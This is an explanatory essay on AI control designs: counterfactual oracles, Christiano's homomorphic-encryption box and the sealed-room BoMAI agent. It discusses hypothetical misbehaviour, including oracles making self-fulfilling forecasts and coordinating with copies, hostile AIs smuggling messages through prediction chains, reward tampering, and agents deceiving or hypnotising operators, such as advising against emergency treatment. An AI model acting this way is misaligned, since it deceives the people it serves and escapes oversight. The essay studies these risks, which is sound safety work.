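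The forecast of 0 is self-confirming, meaning it comes true because people believe it. An oracle rewarded for accuracy prefers this forecast because it is exactly right, while a forecast of 100 is always off by 10. The oracle doesn't need to dislike the company or want anything from the crash.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes worry about the same incentive on a larger scale. Human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, whether a purely predictive AI would push people into such strange outcomes depends on how self-confirming those outcomes are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can explore them well enough to find a forecast that works. A superintelligence would presumably be good at exploring them.

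A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, the government may rescue the bank. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, evaluates how likely an influential market oracle's predictions are to be self-negating rather than self-fulfilling. An oracle that loses reward whenever a warning turns out false has a reason not to warn people about disasters they could prevent.

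Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking a low-bandwidth oracle questions where naming an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. They prefer questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle stays silent is still the best answer when it speaks. For example, naming the region where the next large earthquake will strike doesn't affect where it strikes. By contrast, naming the share that will rise most can affect which one does. If being named raises a share by ten percentage points, the oracle can name any share within ten points of the leader and be right.

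### Scoring only the erased forecasts

The counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees. It works as follows:

1. People ask for some quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as the share price in three months. The oracle writes down a forecast, o.
2. A random device then decides whether to erase the forecast. Suppose that it does so 1 time in 100.
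3. The other 99 times, the oracle immediately shuts down with a reward of 0. Only then do people read the forecast.
4. If the device chooses erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for being close.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S scores accuracy. S must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting the true average of the possible outcomes. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

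This makes a large difference in the share price example. The table compares an oracle that always gets a score after people read its forecast with a counterfactual oracle that faces a 1 in 100 chance of erasure.

| Forecast | Expected reward if people read it first | Expected reward for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −101 |

When erasure happens, no lender sees the forecast and the company survives. A forecast of 100 is then wrong by 10, so its squared error is 100. Erasure has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, so the expected reward is −1. A forecast of 0 is wrong by either 90 or 110, so its average squared error is 10,100 and its expected reward is −101. The counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts 100.

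The escape output e doesn't help the oracle either. If people read e, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0. If erasure happens, nobody reads e and the oracle loses points for a bad forecast. The oracle reports E(F | E), the expected value of F given that erasure happened, and its output cannot change that value.

The chance of erasure multiplies every possible reward equally, so in theory a chance of one in a million would lead to the same forecast. But the device must decide whether to erase the forecast after the oracle has answered. If the oracle knew that people were going to read its forecast, it would expect a reward of 0 whatever it wrote and have no reason to be accurate. The oracle must also be unable to interfere with the device. With the squared-error score, it loses points at every erasure, so it would prevent erasures if it could.

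Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, company *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. With one, it made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 without one made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts remained wrong because it was predicting the profits companies would have made if nobody had seen the forecasts.

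An oracle aiming for accurate published forecasts would instead have settled on 10.5 for that company, since that forecast produces a profit of 10.5. The experiment shows that the arithmetic works, but it is no evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep to the rules, because a network with 128 hidden units could not have planned an escape.

### Warnings and next year's research

A counterfactual forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it is a poor guide to a market that reacts to the oracle's forecasts, but it is what people need from a warning. Suppose the oracle forecasts that a dam will burst in March, and engineers read this and drain the reservoir. The dam holds, but the oracle's score doesn't suffer, because it depends only on what happens when nobody reads the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future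 risks want predictions that negate themselves.

The design is less useful for forecasting the largest dangers. If a hostile AI would destroy the scoring system, the oracle would receive no score in that future, so it has no incentive to account for it. It might give an excellent forecast of next year's wheat harvest on the assumption that civilisation survives, even if it gives survival a low probability.

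The oracle can answer many questions at once, with a reward equal to the sum of the separate scores, and its answers can be any length. But people must specify each question precisely enough for a machine to score the answer, and they must be prepared to find out the answer themselves. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, the forecast is informative only if they would test the treatment after an erasure.

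The oracle can also predict text. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong wrote that the best questions for the counterfactual oracle were those that automate or speed up difficult human work. One entry in *Contest* proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on a forum for alignment researchers during some future period. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the researchers carry on as usual, and a program later compares their posts with the oracle's version. Otherwise, the researchers can read the predicted posts without waiting for that period to pass.

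This comes closer to a pivotal act than anything a proof checker could release. Researchers could study the predicted year of work, ask for the year after that, and so on. If this worked thirty times in a row, they would have thirty years of research within weeks or months, which resembles Arbital's proposal to run copied researchers at high speed. With a 1 in 100 chance of erasure each time, they would get through all thirty steps without an erasure about 74% of the time. After an erasure, they would have to spend a year doing that year's work themselves.

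The research would only be as good as what those people would have written unaided, though, and the scoring program could make it worse. A program that judges the similarity of two texts probably has weaknesses, and a superintelligence might earn a higher score with a string that exploits them than with a good prediction. People would then read that string 99 times out of 100. The entry suggested falling back on a simpler measure of similarity, which would be harder to exploit but worse at recognising the same idea in different words.

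Training is also slow. At a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples, and each example may take months to resolve. A higher chance of erasure would speed up training, but people would receive fewer answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world that the machine uses for planning. People would receive every answer, but the answers would be only as good as the machine's model of that world.

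### When other oracles answer

The counterfactual oracle's answer is safe to score only if the world in which it is erased contains no similar answers. People can easily break this condition by accident, because if erasure deprives them of an important forecast, they will want to ask another oracle. The first oracle can foresee this, so it predicts a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast, and the self-confirming forecasts return. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

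A commenter in *Oracle paper*, a discussion of this work, suggested telling the oracle to assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. The reply was that the oracle would then be predicting the behaviour of people who keep asking and getting nothing. If each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million, and people who had just seen that happen might behave very oddly.

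Competing laboratories can cause the same problem without anyone breaking the rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own forecast, but takes into account that people will read the other's. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's market, if one oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for the company that would have made 6, the other predicts 7.8. The first then moves to 8.88 and the second to about 9.53. Their forecasts approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

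Neither oracle in this example has a bad goal, and they don't need to communicate because each can work out what the other will forecast. The laboratories could solve the problem by sharing one random device that erases both forecasts together, but they would have to cooperate and know about every other oracle in use.

Long answers create another danger. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the message they would want to send to their present selves a week from now. If a hostile AI takes over during that week, while the oracle's answer is unread, it can write the message. The oracle, designed only to predict accurately, then delivers the hostile AI's text to people in the present. If people next week are also using an oracle, their message may contain text from the week after, so a hostile AI that arises decades from now could in principle influence the present through a chain of predictions.

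A contestant called cousin_it won $150 for finding this flaw, and also worked out a partial remedy in which everyone stops using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure. The world it predicts then contains no other oracle, which breaks the chain. The remedy is only partial because a hostile AI that arises within those N days can still write a message. Another commenter pointed out that it would do so only if it were willing to spend effort in its own world to gain power in a world where the erasure never happened. That is a strange motive, but it would be unwise to assume that a hostile AI would lack it.

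### A goal that lasts for one question

According to *Oracle AI*, an oracle that can affect the world through its answers is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals. Anyone who could specify those goals could build a friendly AI directly and wouldn't need an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs are meant to avoid that requirement. Their reward formulas contain nothing about human welfare, and the oracle needs only the limited goal of earning the reward for the current question by the end of the episode.

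That goal is much easier to write down than friendliness, but the machine must still have it. One commenter in *Oracle paper* asked what would happen if the counterfactual oracle always gave a dangerous answer, knowing that people would eventually read it and release the oracle. Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward has no interest in what happens after its episode. The commenter objected that this assumed the AI would "play nice", and Armstrong answered that people give the oracle its reward function, so they can make that function episodic.

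This answer is right for a machine that directly maximises a formula someone typed in. It is less convincing for a trained neural network, whose developers can choose the rewards but can't directly choose what the network ends up wanting. An oracle that cared about its accuracy over its whole existence could behave perfectly in training and later use its answers to obtain easier questions. Rubi and Johannes thought that training might well produce an oracle that cares about one question at a time, but knew of no way to guarantee it or test for it. (Training a predictor to have no goals at all is a separate proposal.)

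Even an oracle with a correctly installed episodic goal may cooperate with other oracles. Another commenter in *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that expects earlier oracles to have reasoned as it does. If it gives an answer that would help a freed oracle release all the others, the earlier ones probably did too, and one of them may already be free and about to rescue it before it shuts down. The answer can't affect the past, but the oracle might treat it as evidence about the past and choose accordingly. Rubi and Johannes likewise warn that an oracle that reasons this way could cooperate with past and future copies of itself even though it cares about only one question.

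If the oracle's goal turns out to be wrong, a low-bandwidth oracle still has to choose from the list. A counterfactual oracle can write long answers, and people read 99 out of 100 of them, so a misaligned one could tell them anything. People could combine the designs by making a counterfactual oracle choose from eight answers. It would then have no incentive to make self-confirming forecasts and could misuse only three bits per answer, but its answers would be too short to contain next year's research.

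## An encrypted box that may release only a verified friendly AI

A proof checker is useful because a simple program can check work that only a superintelligence could do. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano applied the same idea to something far more valuable than a theorem. People would ask an unfriendly superintelligence, which he calls Hal, to write a friendly one, and a verifier would decide whether anything came out. To stop Hal from sending other messages, even through the heat of its computer, they would encrypt everything it does:

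1. People encrypt Hal's code, along with any information about the world that it needs. They run it in encrypted form, isolated from the secret key.
2. After a fixed time they destroy Hal. Its output, which is still encrypted, should be the code of a successor.
3. The verifier checks, also under encryption, whether the successor is friendly. People decrypt only its verdict, which is one bit.
4. If the verdict is no, they decrypt nothing else. If it is yes, they run the successor under encryption and decrypt only the message it sends out.

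If this worked, it would probably be a pivotal act, because people would have a friendly superintelligence to advise them.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

A computer normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it. Homomorphic encryption lets the computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer, without decrypting either. *Fully* homomorphic encryption allows any calculation. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had found the first such scheme shortly before Christiano wrote.

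Suppose a hospital wants a data centre to compute with patients' test results without seeing them. The hospital picks a secret odd number, say 101. It encrypts each result, a 1 or a 0, by adding a small number to a multiple of 101. The small number is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The hospital might encrypt a 1 as 7 × 101 + 3 = 710, and a 0 as 12 × 101 + 2 = 1,214.

The data centre multiplies 710 by 1,214 and sends back 861,940. The hospital divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 6, which is even, so the answer is 0. That is correct, since 1 × 0 = 0. If the data centre adds the numbers instead, it gets 1,924, which leaves a remainder of 5. This is odd, so the answer is 1.

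Multiplying two bits shows whether both are 1, and adding them in this way shows whether exactly one of them is. Enough of these operations can carry out any computation of fixed length, such as running an AI for an hour. But the small added numbers grow during the calculation, and once one of them reaches 101, the hospital may decrypt the wrong answer. Real schemes use enormous numbers and must keep refreshing the encrypted data to shrink this noise, which is a large part of why they are slow.

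### What the encryption hides

In Christiano's box, the supervisor is in the hospital's position and Hal is the data. Whatever Hal is thinking, the computer performs the same operations on numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Hal therefore can't use the machine's heat or radio emissions to send a message. If it could, an observer could use those emissions to tell an encrypted superintelligence from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption.

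One commenter suggested that Hal might send Morse code by pausing. Christiano replied that an encrypted program can't pause. An ordinary computer skips steps that a program doesn't need, but a computer running an encrypted program can't identify those steps. It has to work through both sides of every choice and run every loop to its maximum length, so the run takes just as long if Hal does nothing. Another commenter worried that Hal could search for thoughts whose encrypted form spelled out a message. But each encryption uses secret random numbers, so Hal can't predict what its encrypted thoughts will look like.

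The key is harder to protect. A computer that uses it gives off emissions of its own, and a curious supervisor might decrypt an output that had failed the test. Christiano suggested destroying the key and keeping a reduced version that could decrypt only a certified successor's message. He thought this was probably impossible on ordinary computers but possible on quantum ones. He later mentioned credible proposals for program obfuscation, which lets people run a program without being able to read it. He described it as a more natural tool, but one that would be even slower.

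Encryption also can't hide that Hal is running. A commenter imagined switching Hal on and then realising that it might have created humanlike minds, which it could torture until somebody let it out. Hal wouldn't have to send this threat, because the supervisor could think of it unprompted. Christiano thought that running Hal this way was no worse than having its code exist. The supervisor is also in a good position to ignore demands, because the supervisor can't hear any and the machine destroys Hal at a fixed time.

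This assumes that nobody can break the encryption efficiently. If the mathematical problem behind it is hard enough, Hal's intelligence doesn't help it break the encryption, which Christiano saw as the beauty of using cryptography. But nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question, because it would show that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check.

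Anthropic's 2026 work on AES, a widely used cipher, gives little reason to expect encryption to fail suddenly. According to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, the company's attack works on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has at least 10. The attack needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations and 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of messages the attacker chooses, and it is only a modest improvement on a 2013 attack. However, AES relies on different mathematics from homomorphic encryption, and a superintelligence would be a far stronger attacker.

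### A test for friendliness

Christiano agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point. Under his design, people do not have to give Hal the right goals, but the hardest part of alignment becomes building a verifier that can recognise the right goals in an AI written by a hostile superintelligence.

Testing the successor in simulated dilemmas, even a million of them, can't show that it is friendly, because Hal could submit a program that behaves perfectly until 2040 and then kills everyone. The verifier needs something closer to a proof about everything the successor will ever do, and that requires a formal definition of friendliness.

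In a comment on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that people were very unlikely ever to be able to verify a hostile superintelligence's work but unable to build a friendly AI directly. The proofs he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI repeatedly rewrote itself. They would start from a fairly simple AI built by trusted people and wouldn't work on a finished mind from a hostile source. Another commenter compared the idea to space suits for horses, which nobody ever made because by the time people could reach the Moon, they could also build electric rovers.

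Christiano replied that the verifier can accept only AIs written in a special form that is easy to check and reject all others, including nearly every friendly one, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. He added that anyone who hopes to prove that an AI is friendly will need a test at least this good.

In one supporter's sketch of how this might work, people start with a program they know is friendly and a set of changes they can prove will keep it friendly. Hal must submit a much more intelligent program, along with the sequence of changes that leads to it. A computer can check each change in turn, even if no human could have found the sequence.

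This is a good reason to think that checking could be much easier than building, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. But it doesn't provide the friendly starting program or the list of safe changes, and Christiano conceded that describing friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. The test can reject any number of friendly AIs without doing harm, but it must not accept even one unfriendly AI, because Hal may find the one that passes.

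One commenter proposed using several verifiers that work in different ways. If each has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that Hal can exploit, and the flaws are independent, there is only a 25% chance that Hal can fool two of them. But nobody could be confident that the flaws were independent, since two teams of programmers might share the same mistaken idea of friendliness.

In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) instead proposes putting several very different superintelligences in separate boxes and having them check one another's proofs of alignment, on the theory that they couldn't coordinate a lie. Negozio acknowledges that the plan assumes people can build such different systems and secure boxes for them, that it needs a lot of computing power, and that more boxes raise the overall risk of an escape.

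Even with a perfect verifier, Hal could submit nothing, just as the AI behind a proof checker could withhold a proof. People might then try again with a similar AI and more computing power. One commenter pointed out that this AI would be more likely than a friendly one to pursue Hal's goals.

A limited goal, such as getting something accepted before the deadline, would give Hal a reason to submit a successor. But Hal would take the easiest way through the test, so it might exploit a flaw in the verifier even without malice. The successor needs to be truly friendly, because people will read its message and probably do what it recommends.

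People could also use the encrypted box to ask an AI for something easier to verify than friendliness. Christiano's example was a short program that correctly predicts some set of physical measurements. People could build a verifier for such a program today, and they could decrypt only the fact that a simple explanation exists. That result would be about as useful as a single bit from a proof checker.

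### What a day of computing would cost

Estimates suggest that computing with fully homomorphic encryption is about 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than ordinary computation. A rough comparison gives the higher figure, since schemes that encrypt each bit separately take about a millisecond per operation on a standard processor, while an ordinary instruction takes about a nanosecond.

Even that figure understates the slowdown, because an ordinary instruction handles 32 bits at once, and imitating it can take hundreds of encrypted operations or more. Multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers can take about nine seconds, billions of times longer than usual. But some schemes pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted block and process them together. They suit neural networks, which repeat the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, so the lower figure may be more realistic for an AI.

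| Slowdown | Basis | Time for a one-day computation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Christiano's hope for future methods, and optimistic forecasts for specialised chips | About 3 months |
| 1,000 | Low end of the estimates | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | High end of the estimates | About 2,700 years |
| 2 billion | Christiano's rough guess for the methods of 2010 | About 5.5 million years |

Using more machines could shorten the computing time if the work can be divided among them, but it wouldn't reduce the total cost. If a day of computing normally costs $100,000, the same work under encryption would cost between $100 million and $100 billion, depending on the estimate. These figures exclude training. An AI that becomes superintelligent during ordinary training has already run without encryption, so cautious developers would have to encrypt the training too.

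*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes using secure multi-party computation, a method that cryptographers invented in the 1980s and that needs much less computation. It splits the AI's code among at least three computers so that no single computer's share reveals anything about the code. For example, to hide the number 5, the supervisor draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at 5, then gives each computer one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 5, but a single point reveals nothing, even to someone with unlimited computing power, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. The computers can add and multiply numbers hidden this way, though they must exchange messages to multiply.

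Splitting Hal into shares held by separate computers doesn't rely on an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. In a demonstration using the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, the protected program took about three times as long as the unprotected one. But the unprotected program needed about a third of a second per step, which suggests that it wasn't well optimised, and the slowdown could be much worse for an AI running on efficient hardware. The computers would also have to follow the protocol and keep their shares apart, because any two of them could reconstruct Hal from their shares.

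Christiano himself lost interest in the idea. When someone proposed a bounty for practical homomorphic encryption, he replied that even a tenfold slowdown would probably be too much, and that more mundane protection against side channels would be far less burdensome. He also doubted that side channels were an important part of the problem. He expected that AI systems, whether deployed widely or used inside companies, would be able to cause a lot of trouble well before an AI under such tight restrictions could transform the world. In a late comment under the original proposal, he wrote that he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the scheme.

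His objection depends on how superintelligence arrives. The 2010 proposal begins with somebody bringing the supervisor a design for a self-improving AI that nobody has yet run. The box might then be worth almost any amount of resources. If AI instead improves gradually while companies sell each new version, which they have strong commercial reasons to do, weaker systems will already be in use when Hal goes into its box.

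## An agent sealed in a room with its operator

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed locking a person in with the machine, whereas the encrypted box keeps people as far from the superintelligence as possible. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is an agent that converses in text with a supervisor, called the operator, who can give it almost any task. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent would eventually have no incentive to gain power outside the room.

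The danger they had in mind comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Suppose a laboratory rewards an agent for good research proposals. A weak agent can earn the reward only by writing them. A capable enough agent could seize control of the laboratory, set its own reward to the maximum and stop anyone from interfering. That would earn it more reward than research on any subject.

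### One conversation behind a closed door

BoMAI works in separate episodes:

1. The operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave while the door is closed.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but this ends the episode first, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button.
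4. The operator leaves with whatever they have learned. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

The agent is myopic, meaning that it cares only about its total reward in the current episode. Suppose it could persuade the operator to go home and build a copy of it, which would then take over the power grid. The operator would have to open the door first, and by then the agent has received its last reward for the episode. Control of the power grid therefore can't increase its total reward, and if the operator left early, the agent has lost the rewards for the remaining steps. Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if influence over the outside world doesn't help it earn reward. Such an agent may still know a great deal about that world.

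Cohen and colleagues need a person in the room to give the agent rewards, because nobody knows how to write a program that scores a research agenda or a good argument. They say that a program could give the rewards for simple tasks, and that having a person in the room is not a safety measure.

### How well the agent performs

BoMAI has no built-in model of how the room works, so it considers a vast collection M of world-models, programs that predict what the operator will type and what reward each action will bring. Each model ν has a prior w(ν), the probability the agent gives it before seeing any evidence. At the start of episode *i*, the agent picks the model that is most probable given the evidence so far, ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾, and plans the episode as if that model were true.

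Sometimes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode. This happens with probability p_exp = min{1, η × IG}, where IG is how much the agent expects to learn from the episode and η is a constant. Cohen explained in the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the mentor is there because an agent that explored out of curiosity would eventually try killing everyone to check whether that was "a weird cheat code".

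The performance results assume that M contains the true environment μ, that the agent's list of possible mentors includes the real one, and that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. πʰ is the mentor's policy, πᴮ is BoMAI's, and V_μ is the reward each can expect in an episode in the true environment.

| Result | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | E[Σ p_exp²] < ∞ | The chance that the mentor takes over falls to zero |
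| Optimal prediction | P_ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ → P_μ | The agent's forecasts for an episode approach the true probabilities, whether it or the mentor is acting |
| Human-level intelligence | lim inf [V_μ(πᴮ) − V_μ(πʰ)] ≥ 0 | In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would |

The last two results hold with probability 1. None of the three shows that BoMAI would be a superintelligence. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be vastly superhuman, because no person comes close to learning all they could from their own observations. That is plausible for an agent with unlimited computing power, but they offer it as speculation.

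### Learning the wrong lesson about reward

The closed-door argument shows that outside influence is useless to the agent, but the agent must also believe this, and its experience might support a different belief. A computer stores each reward in its memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. The agent might therefore consider two models, one in which its reward is the number the operator types and another in which it is whatever number the memory ends up holding.

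Suppose a good answer would earn a reward of 0.8. The agent could instead print a strange story that earns only 0.3 but leads the operator to have a technician change the stored number to 1 next week. The story's reward is 0.3 under the first model and 1 under the second. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models have predicted every past reward equally well, so which one the agent believes depends on its prior.

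Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a prior that penalizes memory use. Each model is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode, it must output all of that episode's rewards using only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. The first model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is closed and update it between episodes. The second has to compute what the technician will do next week before it can output today's reward, using only the ℓ cells.

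The prior is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½ and the second model needs twenty more cells, it starts out about a million times less probable. The two models fit the evidence equally well, so this ratio never changes.

A model is benign if the quantity it treats as reward doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The safety theorem is

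lim(β→0) P[∃i₀ ∀i > i₀: ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign] = 1.

People can make it as likely as they want that the agent eventually uses only benign models, by making the memory penalty severe enough. The theorem relies on the earlier assumption about M and also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Its most questionable assumption is that any non-benign model that predicts almost perfectly must use more memory during an episode than the true model does.

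This seems reasonable, since describing a room and a technician takes more space than describing the room alone. But the words "almost perfectly" matter, because a model with a slightly cruder picture of the room could use the memory it saves to describe the technician. The assumption rules this out only for models so accurate that they can't save any memory on the room, and nobody knows how accurate a model must be for that.

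The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network with an above-median score on each of ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. Tasks with more variables generally needed larger networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with twenty-four, though another task with twenty-four variables needed only 400. They don't claim to have settled the question, and suggest that a better test would be to enlarge a single environment and see whether modelling it takes more memory.

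### A treatment plan the doctor likes

When the door opens, the operator leaves the room having read a long text from the agent. This makes the box far more useful than a proof checker, but the agent chose that text to earn a high reward before the door opened.

A doctor operating the agent might ask it for a plan to treat a patient with a rare cancer. The agent can think of two. The first has a 60% chance of success, but it combines drugs in an unfamiliar way, and the doctor would give it a reward of 0.6. The second has only a 20% chance, but it comes with an elegant explanation that agrees with everything the doctor already believes, and it would earn 0.95. The agent prints the second plan because it earns the higher reward. The patient's outcome will become clear only after the episode has ended, too late to affect that reward.

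The rule that makes the agent unambitious also makes it indifferent to whether its plan works. The doctor can't solve this by waiting to see whether the patient recovers before giving the reward. The agent would then have something to gain from events outside the room, and falsifying the medical record might be easier than curing cancer.

Wei Dai, a contributor to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, gave a simpler example. An operator describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The right answer is yes, but the agent says no, because a frightened operator would leave and the agent would get 0 reward for the rest of the episode. A single reward that ends the episode would remove much of this incentive. Cohen conceded the larger point that the agent can only do tasks the operator can judge without leaving, which include giving a plausible-sounding answer to a hard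 question but not giving the true one.

For some tasks, the agent's output can be properly tested inside the room. The agent could write a program that must pass a set of tests, or a proof for a verifier to check. Cohen also suggested a machine that would synthesize a protein from the agent's text and measure how it behaves, although a chemistry laboratory would make the room harder to seal.

For everything else, Cohen and colleagues rely on repetition. If a convincing plan turns out to be faulty, the operators learn from it, and in the next episode they can ask for the best argument that a new plan will fail. Cohen and colleagues consider deception by BoMAI a failure that people can safely tinker with, since an unambitious agent isn't trying to turn it into a catastrophe. This is a fair reply when mistakes do little harm, as when a cancer researcher tests ten bad ideas on cells in a dish.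 It is less convincing when a doctor learns that the ideas are bad by treating ten patients with them.

Repetition is also slow. Wei Dai pointed out that the agent writes its criticism to sound convincing too, so people need a criticism of the criticism, and so on through an enormous tree of arguments. This is a particular problem for the most valuable request, which is how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions. Cohen said he would ask for this and then ask why the answer would fail. A correct answer could make a pivotal act possible, but it would be among the hardest for an operator to judge.

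*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposed two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes/no question, and both lose if the door opens early. This helps if it is easier to expose a bad argument than to make it convincing.

In the other variant, the agent gets no reward and instead tries to make the operator better at forecasting. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of some event, such as the tumour shrinking within three months, and writes down its probability, *p*. The agent's score is log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The agent estimates that score from a record of how earlier events turned out, and the design stops it from believing that its actions can change the record. If the treatment will fail, the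 agent loses 2.3 points when the doctor leaves 90% confident in it but only 0.1 when the doctor leaves 10% confident, so it has a reason to tell the doctor the truth about the elegant plan.

The agent still has no reason to find a better plan. Cohen noticed a related problem with an older version, which might answer a question about curing cancer by teaching the operator economics, if the operator's forecasts were weakest there.

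### When the operator is the easiest target

One commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be the easier way to earn the reward. Cohen expected manipulation to be fairly hard. He suggested dividing the room and having a second person, who could only end the episode, watch the operator for signs of hypnosis. Wei Dai thought there was more than a 90% chance that something like hypnosis would be the agent's best strategy if the conversation was long enough. He also worried that the operator might leave with a persuasive but harmful world view that the agent had invented to get higher rewards.

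The agent wouldn't be trying to spread that idea, so a disaster is less likely than if an ambitious AI had chosen it for that purpose. Cohen compared the risk to the worry that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. People were right to check, but nobody had designed the bomb to do that. The comparison is less reassuring for thousands of conversations than for one.

The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by leaving and doing nothing. This works if the operator stays calm enough to realize that.

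### Before the limit, and without a perfect room

The safety theorem guarantees that dangerous episodes eventually stop, but it doesn't establish when. It allows any finite number of episodes in which the agent plans with a non-benign model, and one such episode might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A very small β also delays useful behaviour, because the agent needs more evidence before it accepts any model detailed enough to be accurate.

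Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period is safe too. The mentor can teach the agent almost at once that an open door means no more reward. Because the agent never observes the outside world directly, it should learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the world outside. They call this argument "hand-waving", but it seems a sensible guess about the order in which an agent would learn things.

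Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for suggesting that a short program might describe a simulated world in which intelligent aliens evolve, predict BoMAI's observations correctly for a long time, and then change their predictions to influence our world. Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that such models would dominate the early draft's prior at some point, and agreed that this was very high. He and his colleagues later replaced that prior with the one that penalizes memory.

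Nobody could run BoMAI, because its set of world-models, M, must contain the true environment, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternative worlds. Christiano asked why anyone with such a good model of physics wouldn't just simulate a person and give them a long time to think. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, an impractical method of playing games perfectly that came before programs such as AlphaZero. They hope engineers could add the closed door and the short horizon to a practical AI. The proofs wouldn't automatically carry over, and Cohen acknowledged that people would have to check whether each approximation broke the safety result.

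The room is closer to something people could build. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the installation and kill the operator. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a large company could afford to build it, and they consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. Their main engineering worry is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. They also considered neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

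BoMAI's room is sealed to remove the agent's reason to seek power, which is a different purpose from ordinary containment. If a message could get out during an episode, somebody outside could act on it in time to change the agent's reward, and the agent would again have a reason to seek power. When a commenter doubted that a door could hold a superintelligence, Cohen replied that if the commenter was right, the setup was not safe.

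### A goal that ends when the door opens

BoMAI needs a limited goal and an accurate belief that nothing outside the room can help it achieve that goal. It doesn't have to be friendly or obedient. It can be completely indifferent to the patient, and it gives the doctor whatever earns approval, even if the doctor wanted the better plan.

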